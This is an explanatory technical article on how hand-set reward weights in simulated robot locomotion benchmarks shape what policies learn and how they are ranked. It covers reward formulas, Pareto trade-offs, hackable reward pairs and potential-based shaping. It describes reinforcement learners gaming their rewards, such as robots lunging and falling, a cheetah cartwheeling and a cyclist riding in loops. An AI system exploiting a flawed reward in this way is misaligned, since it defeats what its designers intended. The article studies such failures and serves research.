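# Hand-set reward weights in simulated locomotion benchmarks, and how a high score can miss the intended task

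## The locomotion benchmarks and their reward formulas

Researchers test reinforcement learning algorithms on locomotion benchmarks, which are simulated robots with a fixed scoring rule. In reinforcement learning, a program improves at a task by trial and error, guided by a number called the reward that it receives after each action. The most widely used robots are Hopper (one leg), Walker2d (two legs), HalfCheetah, Ant (four legs) and Humanoid, and each has to move forward. Their reward is a weighted sum that adds points for speed and, on most of the robots, for staying upright, and subtracts points for effort and sometimes for contact with the ground. People set the weights by hand, and researchers use the same sum as the score when they compare algorithms. A badly chosen weight can therefore affect both what a robot learns and which algorithm looks best.

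### Policies, episodes and returns

At each short time step of the simulation, the program reads the robot's state s (such as joint angles and velocities), sends an action a (a list of motor torques), and receives a reward r. The policy, π, is the rule that turns states into actions. *Continuous Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues, 2015), which introduced the DDPG algorithm, defines a policy as a map from states to probability distributions over actions. In this literature, π is usually a neural network, and learning means adjusting its parameters θ. An episode is one run of the robot, from the starting pose until it falls or reaches the time limit.

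The return is the reward added up over an episode. The undiscounted return is the plain sum, r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + …, while the discounted return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, shrinks later rewards by a factor γ for each step of delay. Lillicrap and colleagues set γ to 0.99, as did Duan, Chen and colleagues (2016) in *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control*, which gathered most of these robots into one test suite. At 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one, and a reward 500 steps away for less than 1 per cent. In the current Hopper, 100 steps last 0.8 seconds. The algorithms therefore train on a sum that gives little weight to distant rewards, while the performance figures that Duan and colleagues report use the undiscounted return.

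Many of the algorithms improve a policy by following its policy gradient, the direction in which a small change of θ raises the expected return J fastest. The simplest way to estimate that direction, an algorithm by the name of REINFORCE, averages the following quantity over all the steps the robot has taken:

∇J(θ) ≈ average of ∇ log π(a | s; θ) × (R − b)

Here R is the discounted return from that step onwards, and b is a baseline that depends only on the state and reduces noise. Updating the policy in this direction makes an action more likely if the return that followed it was above the baseline, and less likely if it was below. The learner receives information about the hopping or walking the designers intended only through the reward r.

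### MuJoCo, Gym and the robots

The robots are models in MuJoCo (Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact), a physics engine that computes how jointed bodies move and the forces where they touch something. Emanuel Todorov, Tom Erez and Yuval Tassa presented it in 2012. DeepMind later bought it and opened the source code in 2022, according to the Farama Foundation's *MuJoCo* page. The foundation maintains Gymnasium, a library that gives every test environment the same programming interface. *Gymnasium* (2024) presents the library, which succeeds OpenAI's Gym.

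Hopper has three motors, and Walker2d and HalfCheetah have six each. All three move only in a vertical plane. Ant, with eight motors, and Humanoid, with 17, move in three dimensions. Swimmer is a chain of three links with two motors that pushes itself through a viscous fluid and cannot fall over. Gymnasium's full set of MuJoCo environments has eleven tasks, including two for robot arms and HumanoidStandup, in which a humanoid must get to its feet.

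The Farama Foundation's announcement of version 5 traces the benchmark set back to version 0 in 2016. Version 1 repaired configuration errors, versions 2 and 3 followed in 2018, version 4 moved the tasks to DeepMind's new software, and version 5 came with Gymnasium 1.0.0. Scores can depend on the version. In versions 2 to 4 of Walker2d, the left foot had a friction value of 1.9 and the right foot 0.9, so the right foot slipped more easily. Version 5 corrected this, along with faults in the survival bonus and the contact cost. HalfCheetah and Swimmer behave the same in versions 4 and 5, but scores for the other walking robots are not comparable between the two versions.

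The simulated bodies have hardly changed. The Foundation dates them to around 2012 and calls them unrealistic compared with actual robots. It estimates that hundreds if not thousands of papers have used them, and says the algorithms TD3 and SAC can already solve the hardest of them.

### The default rewards

All six rewards are cases of one formula:

r = (forward weight × v) + survival bonus − (control weight × ‖a‖²) − (contact weight × ‖F‖²)

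The speed v is the distance the body moved forward during the step, divided by the duration of the step, and is negative if the robot moves backwards. The robot receives a constant survival bonus on every step on which it counts as not fallen. ‖a‖² is the sum of the squared actions, and multiplied by its weight it gives the control cost. F contains the external forces and torques on the body parts, mainly from the ground.

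The weights below are the version 5 defaults listed on the Farama Foundation's *Hopper*, *Walker2D*, *Half Cheetah*, *Ant*, *Humanoid* and *Swimmer* pages. Every episode lasts at most 1,000 steps.

| Robot | Forward weight | Survival bonus | Control weight | Contact weight | Early termination | Time per step | Full episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1 | 1 | 0.001 | none | torso at 0.7 m or lower, or tilted 0.2 rad (11°) or more | 0.008 s | 8 s |
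| Walker2d | 1 | 1 | 0.001 | none | torso not between 0.8 and 2.0 m, or tilted 1 rad (57°) or more | 0.008 s | 8 s |
| HalfCheetah | 1 | none | 0.1 | none | never | 0.05 s | 50 s |
| Ant | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.0005 | torso below 0.2 m or above 1.0 m | 0.05 s | 50 s |
| Humanoid | 1.25 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.0000005 | torso below 1.0 m or above 2.0 m | 0.015 s | 15 s |
| Swimmer | 1 | none | 0.0001 | none | never | 0.04 s | 40 s |

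Hopper and Ant episodes also end if the simulation becomes unstable. In Hopper, this means a state value other than height has left the range −100 to 100, and in Ant, it means a value is no longer finite. Actions range from −1 to 1, except in Humanoid, where they range from −0.4 to 0.4.

The Humanoid page is inconsistent on two entries. It gives the simulator's internal time step as 0.001 seconds, but uses 0.003 to calculate the 0.015 seconds per step. It also describes the cap on the contact cost in two ways. The formula limits the squared force to 10 before applying the weight, which would keep the cost at or below 0.000005 per step. The list of settings applies the limit of 10 to the cost itself, which is a more plausible design.

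A weight sets an exchange rate between quantities with different units. On Ant, running one motor at full torque for a step subtracts 0.5 points, as much as half a metre per second of speed adds. On Hopper, the same effort offsets one millimetre per second of speed. These rates are arbitrary, which is easy to see in the Farama Foundation's *MO-HalfCheetah*, a multi-objective variant of HalfCheetah. It returns speed and control cost as two separate numbers, and a user gets the ordinary HalfCheetah back by weighting them 1.0 and 0.1. Any other pair of weights would define a different benchmark with the same robot.

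The forward component has a convenient property. Speed is distance divided by time, so when one adds it up over an episode the intermediate positions cancel:

v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ = (final position − starting position) / time per step

The forward part of the undiscounted return is therefore proportional to the distance travelled. Each metre adds 125 points on Hopper and Walker2d, about 83 on Humanoid, 25 on Swimmer, and 20 on Ant and HalfCheetah. Scores on different robots are not on a common scale, even when both have a forward weight of 1.

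### One step of Ant

Suppose the Ant's torso is 0.6 m above the ground. This is inside the permitted range, so the step earns the survival bonus of 1. During the 0.05 s step, the torso moves forward from 3.00 m to 3.10 m. Its speed is therefore 2 metres per second, and the forward component of the reward is 2.0.

Suppose the eight torques are 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.3, −0.3, 0.1 and −0.1. Their squares add up to 1.20, and the control cost is half of that, 0.60.

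To compute the contact cost, the code takes six numbers from the simulator for each of 13 body parts (three for force, three for torque), clips all 78 to the range −1 to 1, and squares them. For example, suppose only two feet are on the ground, so that twelve of the numbers are nonzero. If eight of those are clipped to 1 or −1 and the other four are 0.5, the squares add up to 8 + 4 × 0.25 = 9, and the contact cost is 9 × 0.0005 = 0.0045.

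r = 1 + 2.0 − 0.60 − 0.0045 = 2.3955

The four components differ widely in how much they can change the total reward. The control cost reaches 4.0 with all eight motors at full torque, so the Ant would have to run at 3 metres per second to bring the total to zero. The contact cost reaches only 0.039 with all 78 contact numbers at their limit.

An Ant that repeated this step for a whole episode would cover 100 metres in 50 seconds and score 2,395.5. The Farama Foundation lists a reward threshold, a sort of pass mark, of 6,000. Even with no penalties, the Ant, which is 75 cm tall, would have to cover 250 metres in the same time, or 5 metres per second, to reach that threshold.

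### Where the components came from

Most of these robots are older than the benchmark. The Hopper page credits a 2011 paper by Erez, Tassa and Todorov, and the Humanoid page a 2012 paper by Tassa, Erez and Todorov. Both papers are about planning methods, which work out movements from a known model of the physics instead of learning by trial. HalfCheetah comes from Paweł Wawrzyński's work on a cat-like running robot, Swimmer from Rémi Coulom's 2002 doctoral thesis, and Ant from a 2015 paper on policy gradients by Schulman and colleagues. Duan and colleagues trace the ideas for the hopper and the walker back to Marc Raibert's work with Murthy and with Hodgins in the 1980s and early 1990s, and the idea for the swimmer to a 1977 physics article.

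Duan and colleagues printed a reward for each robot in 2016, and some of these differ from today's defaults. The 2016 Walker's reward was speed minus 0.005 times the squared actions, with no survival bonus, while today's Walker2d has a bonus of 1 per step. Ant's survival bonus has risen from 0.05 to 1. The 2016 humanoids had a bonus of 0.2 and a forward weight of 1, while the current Humanoid has a bonus of 5 and a forward weight of 1.25. Relative to the reward for speed, the bonus has grown twentyfold on both Ant and Humanoid. The 2016 humanoids also had a penalty for sideways and vertical motion, equal to 0.005 times the squared velocity in those directions, which the current Humanoid lacks.

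Control weights moved in both directions. HalfCheetah's doubled from 0.05 to 0.1 and Ant's rose from 0.005 to 0.5, while Hopper's fell from 0.005 to 0.001 and Swimmer's from 0.005 to 0.0001. These ratios are less certain than the ones for the survival bonus, because the two code bases may not scale actions alike. (The 2016 figures also need some care in the reading. The paper prints the Hopper's tilt rule with the inequality the wrong way round, so that an upright torso would end the episode.)

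Some of the reward terms have a published rationale. Lillicrap and colleagues penalised hard impacts "to encourage smooth rather than hopping gaits", crediting the idea to Schulman and colleagues. They handled falls with a negative reward and early termination, whereas today's benchmarks give a bonus for every step before the fall. Duan and colleagues explain the humanoids' extra penalty as a way to discourage movement away from the forward direction. These reasons explain why a term is included but not why its weight is 0.005 rather than 0.05. Neither paper derives its numbers, and the current documentation pages only list each weight as a default that users can change.

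In its announcement, the Farama Foundation recommends starting a new robot with a control weight of 0 and increasing it as needed. Its examples put two commercial four-legged robots, ANYmal and the Unitree Go1, into the Ant task with control weights of 0.001 and 0.05, compared with the default of 0.5 for the Ant itself. Adjusting the weight this way is a sensible way to get a robot moving, but it suggests that the weights reflect somebody's judgement of when the movement looked good enough, on a particular body and presumably with the algorithms of the day.

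### Why reward anything besides distance

If the goal is to move forward, rewarding speed at every step gives the learner more information than rewarding the distance covered at the end of the episode. The undiscounted total is the same, since the speeds add up to the distance, but per-step rewards show which moments of the episode helped. With only a final reward, a beginner gets almost no information, because a robot applying random torques falls over within moments and nearly all its early episodes end with much the same small number.

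In one group of tasks in the 2016 benchmark, Duan and colleagues placed the Swimmer or the Ant in a maze and gave a single point for reaching the goal, with no reward along the way. Every algorithm that ran on these tasks scored 0.0. The same algorithms made at least some progress on the plain locomotion tasks, which gave feedback at each step. The comparison is not a clean test, since a maze also requires navigation, and the algorithms are a decade old. Still, it shows why designers of that period wanted rewards that gave feedback early and often.

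Rewarding distance also leaves open how the robot should move. A robot can cover ground by rolling, by sliding on its back, or by one long lunge. HalfCheetah's reward has no term for posture and its episodes never end early, so a cheetah that slides along upside down receives the same forward reward as one that runs at the same speed on its feet. Lunging occurred in the 2016 Walker task, which had early termination but no survival bonus. When Duan and colleagues watched the policies that REINFORCE had learned, they saw robots jump forward and fall over, collecting reward quickly but giving up the rest of the episode. REINFORCE averaged 507 points on that task over training, against 1,383 for TNPG, a more careful gradient method. Here the lunging policies also scored worse, and REINFORCE had got stuck on them before finding better ones.

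Survival bonuses, early termination and penalties for effort and impact are attempts to steer learners away from such behaviour. But a component that helps describe good walking can also make walking harder to discover. Duan and colleagues report that because their rewards penalise effort and falling, a robot that cannot yet walk tends to stay where it is, which avoids both penalties, or to dive forward slowly.

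### Reward, return, metric and task

Discussions of these benchmarks often use "reward" to mean several different things, and much of the disagreement about whether the benchmarks are good comes from confusing these meanings.

The standard reward is the per-step formula with its default weights, as in the table above, and the learning algorithm is trained on it. The standard return is the sum of that reward over an episode, without discounting. Papers base their scores on this return but calculate them in different ways. Duan and colleagues averaged the return over every training episode, so that fast learning counts as well as a good final policy. Lillicrap and colleagues tested the policy periodically without its exploration noise, and rescaled the results so that random actions score 0 and a planner with full access to the physics scores 1.

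A task metric is one simple, unweighted measure of the outcome, such as metres travelled. The intended task is what the designers want the robot to do, and it is described only in words. The documentation describes Hopper's goal as making hops that move forward, but the reward formula has no term for hops. Humanoid's own page describes the goal as walking forward as fast as possible without falling over, while the Farama Foundation's overview of the set describes it as running. Most people who watch the videos would add that the gait should be steady and upright, and that the arms should not flail.

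Two Hoppers can earn about the same standard return while behaving differently. In an invented example, one hops steadily at 2 metres per second for the full 8 seconds. It covers 16 metres, worth 2,000 points, and collects 1,000 points in survival bonuses. The other throws itself forward at 4 metres per second and falls after 600 steps. It covers 19.2 metres, worth 2,400 points, and collects 600 points in bonuses. The control cost on Hopper cannot exceed 3 points in an episode, so both returns are about 3,000. The Hopper that fell travelled 3.2 metres farther, but someone who wanted a robot that hops would choose the other.

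## When the highest-scoring policy is not the best one for the task

The two invented Hoppers tie at about 3,000 points only because the survival bonus is 1. With a bonus of 1.1, the steady hopper would lead by 40 points, and with 0.9, the one that throws itself forward would lead by the same amount. Any fixed set of weights ranks some policy first, but a person watching the robots might choose a different one. A benchmark has a mismatched maximum when the policy with the highest standard return is not the best one for the intended task. How easily this happens depends on the geometry of weighted sums.

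### Policies as points

Take one component, such as forward speed, add it up over an episode, and average over many episodes if chance plays a part. The result is a component return: J₁ for the first component, J₂ for the second, and so on. Since the reward at each step is a weighted sum of components, the return is the same weighted sum of component returns:

J_w(π) = w₁J₁(π) + w₂J₂(π) + … + w_kJ_k(π)

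This holds with or without discounting, provided every component gets the same discount. Costs have negative weights.

HalfCheetah's reward has only two components, so each policy can be plotted as a point with speed on the horizontal axis and squared effort on the vertical axis. Policies with the same standard return lie on a straight line, because at the default weights of 1 and −0.1 an extra unit of squared effort cancels 0.1 m/s of extra speed. Higher returns lie on parallel lines farther to the right, so the policy with the highest return is the point on the rightmost of these lines that still touches a point.

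Changing the ratio between the weights tilts the line, so a different policy may score highest. Multiplying every weight by ten doesn't change the tilt, so the ranking of policies depends only on the ratios. With three reward components, the line becomes a plane, but the same reasoning applies.

A reward component with a weight of zero has no effect on the score. The Farama Foundation's *MO-Hopper*, the Hopper counterpart of MO-HalfCheetah, includes a component for jumping height, which has a weight of 0 in the ordinary Hopper. Two Hoppers with the same speed and effort therefore get the same standard score, even if one jumps higher than the other.

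### A threshold in the control weight

Suppose HalfCheetah has only two policies that move. Policy A moves at 1 metre per second with a squared effort of 1 per step, and policy B moves at 4 metres per second with a squared effort of 5 per step. At a control weight of c, A earns 1 − c per step and B earns 4 − 5c. They earn the same reward at c = 0.75. A third policy, lying still with slack motors, earns 0 at any weight.

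| Control weight | A, per step | B, per step | Lying still | Highest return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (HalfCheetah's default) | 0.90 | 3.50 | 0 | B |
| 0.5 (Ant's default) | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0 | B |
| 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0 | B |
| 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0 | A |
| 1.1 | −0.10 | −1.50 | 0 | lying still |

If the designers' real view of effort, including worn gears and flat batteries, implies a weight of 0.5, the default of 0.1 is too low by a factor of five but does no harm, because B is the best policy at both weights. If their view implies a weight of 0.8, A is better (0.2 against 0), and the benchmark ranks the wrong policy first. Close to the threshold, raising the weight by less than 3 per cent, from 0.74 to 0.76, reverses the choice. The size of an error in the weight is therefore a poor guide to its harm, because the error leads to the wrong choice of policy only if a threshold lies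 between the weight in use and the weight the designers would have wanted.

The score is more sensitive to the weight. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers B's return over a full episode from 3,500 to 1,500, though the robot moves exactly as before.

A graph of the highest attainable return against the weight consists of straight segments, one for each policy that scores highest over some range of weights, with kinks at 0.75 and 1. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that the optimal value is always a convex, piecewise-linear function of the weights. In *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014), Roijers and colleagues use the term convex coverage set for the policies needed to attain the highest return at every weight. Here the set is B, A and lying still.

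Real robots have more than three ways to behave, and abrupt switches happen only when there are gaps between the options. If a cheetah could instead run at any speed v with a squared effort of v²/4, the highest-scoring speed would be 2/c. Raising the weight c from 0.5 to 0.55 would lower that speed smoothly from 4 to about 3.6 m/s, so a 10 per cent error in the weight would change the speed by roughly 10 per cent. In a locomotion task, the highest-scoring behaviour probably changes smoothly within a gait and abruptly between a walk, a gallop and a slide.

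Designers rarely know where the thresholds are. Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* that when objectives have different units, practitioners have to find the weights by trial and error. The weights can also mislead anyone who reads them as priorities. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024) observe in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* that an objective on a much larger scale than the others can dominate the sum even with a small weight. Judging a weight therefore requires multiplying it by how much its component varies between the policies being compared.

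### Which trade-offs weights can reach

Another policy, C, jogs at 2 m/s with a squared effort of 2.5. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every reward component and strictly better on at least one. Neither A nor B dominates C, because C is faster than A and takes less effort than B, and a designer might well like C best. Researchers call an undominated policy Pareto optimal, and the set of all such policies the Pareto front.

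Yet no control weight gives C the highest score. C comes closest at a weight of 0.75, where it scores 0.125 and A and B both score 0.25. At lower weights B leads C by more, and at higher weights A does. On the sheet of paper, C lies slightly behind the straight line from A to B, so a sliding line always touches A or B last.

Randomising between A and B fills the dent. Choosing A with probability 5/8 and B with probability 3/8 before each episode gives an average squared effort of 2.5, the same as C's, and an average speed of 2.125 m/s, which is higher than C's. If randomised policies are allowed, C is no longer Pareto optimal, and a designer who cares only about averages has no reason to choose it.

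The general result applies to a finite Markov decision process, a model with finitely many states and actions in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. A policy's visit count for a state and action is the expected number of times it takes that action in that state, with later visits discounted. The policy's expected return is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the reward for that state and action. If a coin toss before each episode selects one of two policies, the mixture's visit counts are therefore an average of the two policies' counts, and its return is the same average of their returns. A single policy can match the mixture's counts, without an initial coin toss to remember, by choosing actions in each state in proportion to the mixture's counts there.

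The attainable component returns therefore form a convex set, one that contains the straight segment between any two of its points. In *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) credit the proof of convexity to *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* by Lu, Herman and Yu (2023). They also show that the set is a polytope, a shape with flat sides and corners. Li and colleagues prove that every corner belongs to a deterministic policy, one that always takes the same action in the same state. Because the set has no dents, Qiu and colleagues can show that when policies may be stochastic, each Pareto-optimal policy maximises the weighted sum for some strictly positive weights. They also show that strictly positive weights never select a dominated policy.

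That favors weighted sums, but ties weaken the case for them. In an example from Qiu and colleagues, one action earns 0.2 on the first objective and 0.8 on the second, and another action earns the reverse. Every mixture of the two is Pareto optimal. With equal weights, all of the mixtures score 0.5, and with unequal weights, one of the pure actions scores highest. Someone who wants an equal mixture has to set the weights exactly equal, and even then the learner may return any other mixture. The same happens with A and B at a control weight of 0.75.

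If policies must be deterministic, the guarantee fails, as C shows. *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997) examines the problem for optimisation in general, and *On the Limitations of Scalarisation for Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning of Pareto Fronts* (Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues, 2008) examines it for reinforcement learning. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (Shah and Jeewa, 2025) compares recent algorithms on environments with discrete actions and observations. It reports that methods based on scalarisation, which combine the objectives into one number, often approximate the Pareto front poorly.

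The locomotion benchmarks fall between the two cases. Their policies are usually stochastic in training, but only in a restricted way, since the network outputs an average torque for each motor and adds bell-shaped noise. Abdolmaleki and colleagues note that this limits how well a policy can compromise between competing objectives. Adding noise to an average torque cannot replace a random choice between two whole gaits, and a torque halfway between those for a stroll and a gallop may produce neither. Testing without the noise, as Lillicrap and colleagues did, removes even this randomness. But torques vary continuously, so deterministic gaits between A and B may exist and fill part of the dent without any randomness, though the theorems for finite processes do not establish how much of it.

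A more basic objection to the coin is also that the robot strolls in some episodes and gallops in the others, even though its average speed and effort are fine. A designer who wanted a steady jog would choose C instead. Convexity guarantees that weights can reach every undominated combination of averages, but averages don't measure consistency between episodes.

### What no weights can express

Suppose the designers will accept at most one fall in 100 episodes. A careful policy scores 2,900 points before any penalty for falling and falls in 1 per cent of episodes. A reckless one scores 3,400 and falls in 10 per cent. If each fall deducts P points, the careful policy scores higher when P is above about 5,560. A penalty of 6,000 therefore seems sufficient, since it leaves the careful policy with 2,840 points and the reckless one with 2,800. But a faster reckless policy might score 4,400 before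 penalties and still fall in 10 per cent of episodes. It would then have the highest score after penalties, 3,800, while falling ten times as often as the designers will accept.

Raising the penalty to 20,000 would fix this case, but the new number would again depend on how fast the robots happened to be. A large enough gain in speed can outweigh any finite penalty, whereas a limit holds regardless of the gain. Methods that train under explicit limits exist, but limits are also difficult to set because, as Abdolmaleki and colleagues remark, it is hard to know in advance how much effort a robot will need for a task.

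Adjusting the weights helps even less with a quality that no reward component measures. A HalfCheetah that slides on its back gets the same value on every component as one that runs with equal speed and effort, so no choice of weights can give them different scores. To distinguish them, the designers would have to add a component for posture.

Leaving a quality out of the reward is sometimes harmless. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot that can clean any selection of three rooms, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the robot's reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, it may tie selections that the owner would distinguish, but it never ranks a worse selection above a better one. If it counts only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, and the owner would want the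 reverse. Errors in the rooms' values can also be harmless or harmful. Rewarding all rooms equally is harmless when their true values are 1, 1.5 and 2, but not when the last is 3, because the robot would then rate the first two rooms together above the third alone. Skalse and colleagues' rule of thumb is that a reward can omit details as long as all of them together matter less than any single detail it includes.

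### Hackable pairs of rewards

The same paper turns this idea into a definition. Let R₁ be the reward in use and R₂ the reward that expresses what people really want, with expected returns J₁ and J₂. The pair is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Moving from π to π′ raises the score but makes the result worse. A pair of rewards is never hackable if both rank all the policies identically, which makes them equivalent, or if one is trivial, meaning it gives every policy in the set the same return.

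The main theorem is that there are no other unhackable pairs on any set of policies that contains an open set, which is roughly some policy together with every small variation of it. A policy's score is a weighted sum of its visit counts, so the proof treats visit counts as coordinates and each reward function as a direction in that space. If two rewards are not equivalent, their directions differ, and some small step goes forward along one and backward along the other. An open set always contains two policies that differ by such a step.

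Excluding bad policies does not remove the problem. Skalse and colleagues prove the same result for the set of all policies whose return is within a fixed distance of the maximum, however small that distance, and for the set of all nearly deterministic policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a new proof based on gradients, in which a reversal exists wherever some small change to the policy increases one return and decreases the other.

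Skalse and colleagues show that, for a finite set of policies, any reward forms an unhackable pair with some other reward that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* makes a small correction to this statement by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one straight line.

A benchmark produces a finite set of policies. If a paper compares ten algorithms with five training runs each, it ends up with 50 final policies and 1,225 pairs, and a wrong weight may reverse the order of some pairs or none. Suppose again that the designers' true control weight is 0.5 and the benchmark uses 0.1. On the set {A, B, lying still}, both weights give the same order, so the two rewards are equivalent there. Now add a policy D that uses more effort to run slightly faster, reaching 4.2 m/s with a squared effort of 5.8. At a weight of 0.1,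 D beats B by 3.62 to 3.50, but at 0.5 it loses by 1.30 to 1.50. Finding D makes the pair of rewards hackable, and choosing it over B loses the designers 0.2 points per step under their true weight.

The theorem therefore matters less for a benchmark than it first seems to. It implies that if a standard weight is close to the right one but not equal to it, the two will rank some policies differently. It doesn't show whether an algorithm will find those policies, or whether the difference will be large enough to notice. The result for finite sets doesn't show that the benchmark is safe either, since it guarantees only that some imperfect reward is safe, which may not be the standard one. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and stress that hacking is far from guaranteed when a pair of rewards is hackable. They suggest ignoring small reversals in ranking, or weighting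 reversals by how likely training is to encounter them.

They are strict anyway because nobody can list the reachable policies in advance. They cite Zhang and colleagues, who in 2021 showed a HalfCheetah that moved by cartwheeling and scored so far above earlier results that it broke the simulator. A check on last year's 50 policies would not have covered the cartwheeling policy.

The theorem also covers only finite decision processes, while the robots have continuous states and actions, a case that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* leaves to future work. It also assumes that what people want can be expressed as a reward function. That is uncertain for "a steady upright gait", and without such a function there is no second ranking to compare with the one given by the standard return. I expect the standard return and human judgement to disagree in continuous tasks too, but the theorem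 does not prove it.

A later definition comes closer to describing a proxy reward whose highest-scoring policy is not the best one for the task. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts with a base policy, such as typical human driving, and a proxy reward that correlates with the true reward under that policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true return than the base policy. Suppose A is the base policy and B is the policy that HalfCheetah's default weight selects. If the true control weight is 0.8, B earns 0 and A earns 0.2, so B counts as reward hacking. If the true weight is 0.5, B earns 1.5 and A earns 0.5, so it does not. Most people would conclude the same from these numbers, but the result now depends on the choice of base policy.

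### Extra terms that leave the best policy unchanged

Designers often add a term to help a robot learn, without meaning to change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a class of terms that is safe in this sense. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state. For a step from state s to state s′, add

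F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Over an episode, the discounted extra rewards are

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)) + (γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)) + …

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so after n steps only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the potential is bounded, the first term shrinks towards zero as the episode goes on, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Every policy that starts there gains or loses the same amount, so the ranking of policies does not change.

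For example, let the potential be ten times the height of the torso in metres, with γ = 0.99. A robot that rises from 1.0 to 1.1 m gains 0.99 × 11 − 10 = 0.89 points. When it sinks back, it receives 0.99 × 10 − 11 = −1.1. With the second step discounted, the total is −0.199. A robot that stays at 1.0 m for the same two steps also gets −0.199, so bobbing up and down gains nothing. A plain bonus for rising, with no penalty for sinking, would reward the robot every time it bobbed. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm had this problem in 1998, when they rewarded a simulated cyclist for progress towards a goal and it learned to ride in a loop. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known failures of this sort to extra rewards that were not differences of potentials.

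The cancellation depends on the last term being zero, which it may not be in an undiscounted episode with a time limit. The forward component of the benchmark rewards is an example. Without discounting, speed is exactly a difference of potentials, where the potential Φ is the robot's position divided by the time per step. The part that doesn't cancel is the distance travelled, so a term of this form can define the whole task instead of leaving it unchanged.

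A control cost can change which policy scores highest, even with discounting and endless episodes, because it cannot be written as a potential-based term. Suppose one HalfCheetah kicks its legs and returns to its starting pose, while another lies slack in that pose for the same number of steps. Both start and end in the same state, so any potential would give them the same total. The control cost subtracts points for the first robot's kicks and never restores them, but it subtracts nothing from the second robot's total. In the earlier example, B scores highest with no control cost, and A scores highest with a control weight of 0.76.

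*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that, apart from rescaling the whole reward by a positive factor, adding a potential difference is the only change that is safe in every environment. Any other change may make a worse policy optimal unless one assumes more about the environment. It doesn't always do so. In the example, B still scores highest when the control weight is below 0.75, even though the control cost is not a potential difference. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the analysis to all changes that preserve the optimal policies. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successes of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler, direct reward terms, which lack the guarantee that potential differences provide.

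A survival bonus can change the ranking of policies when a fall ends the episode, because policies that stay up longer collect more of it. If the robot never falls and never runs out of time, all policies collect the same bonus and the ranking does not change. In that case, a bonus of 1 per step is a potential difference: with γ = 0.99 and a potential of −100 in every state, each step adds −99 + 100 = 1.

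## When the reward steers learning to the wrong behaviour: survival bonuses and falling

Early in training, a robot falls in nearly every episode, so the survival bonus affects which of its policies scores higher. The robot learns by changing its current policy a little at a time, rather than by comparing every possible policy, so it can get stuck on a poor one even when the highest-scoring policy is exactly what the designers wanted. A benchmark has a mismatched gradient when small policy changes that raise the standard return do not lead towards the intended task.

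### When a higher return means less distance

Because the return is a weighted sum of component returns, its gradient is the same weighted sum of component gradients:

∇J_w(θ) = w₁∇J₁(θ) + w₂∇J₂(θ) + … + w_k∇J_k(θ)

Let M(θ) be a task metric, such as the expected distance travelled, and let the learner take a small step of size η along ∇J_w. The metric then changes by approximately

ΔM ≈ η × (∇M · ∇J_w) = η × (w₁∇M · ∇J₁ + … + w_k∇M · ∇J_k)

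The dot stands for the inner product, which multiplies the matching entries of two lists of numbers and adds the results. The return rises by about η‖∇J_w‖². A small step therefore raises the return and lowers the metric when ∇M · ∇J_w is negative, meaning the two gradients are more than 90 degrees apart.

Suppose a policy has two parameters. The gradient of its forward component is (3, 0), and the gradient of the number of steps it stays upright is (−4, 3). With a survival bonus of b, the gradient of the return is (3 − 4b, 3b), and its inner product with the forward gradient is 9 − 12b, which is negative when b is above 0.75. At a bonus of 1, a step of size 0.1 adds 1.3 points for survival and removes 0.3 points for speed, so the return rises by 1.0 while the robot covers less ground. At a bonus of 0.5, the same step size raises both components even though their gradients still conflict,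 so a conflict between components does harm only if the weight on the wrong one is large enough.

The condition covers a single small step, so a negative product doesn't prove that the learner will end up with the wrong behaviour. A robot that gives up some distance while it learns to balance may go much farther later. Some algorithms also don't step exactly along the gradient. TNPG, for instance, first multiplies the gradient by a matrix, so the product to check is the one between ∇M and the step the algorithm takes.

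Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution*, computed a separate gradient for each reward component on simulated robot tasks. When the gradient of a secondary component, such as a torque penalty, had a negative inner product with that of a task component, they removed the part that opposed the task gradient. In the example above, with survival as the secondary component, this would turn (−4, 3) into (0, 3). Over 13 tasks, their method beat PPO, a widely used policy gradient algorithm, by an average of 4.6 per cent, and it gained more on tasks with more conflict (a rank correlation of 0.74). The average gain is small, and tasks with a lot of conflict may also differ from the others in other ways. Still, the correlation suggests that conflicting gradients hinder learning with reward functions that people actually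 use.

### Standing still against a lunge

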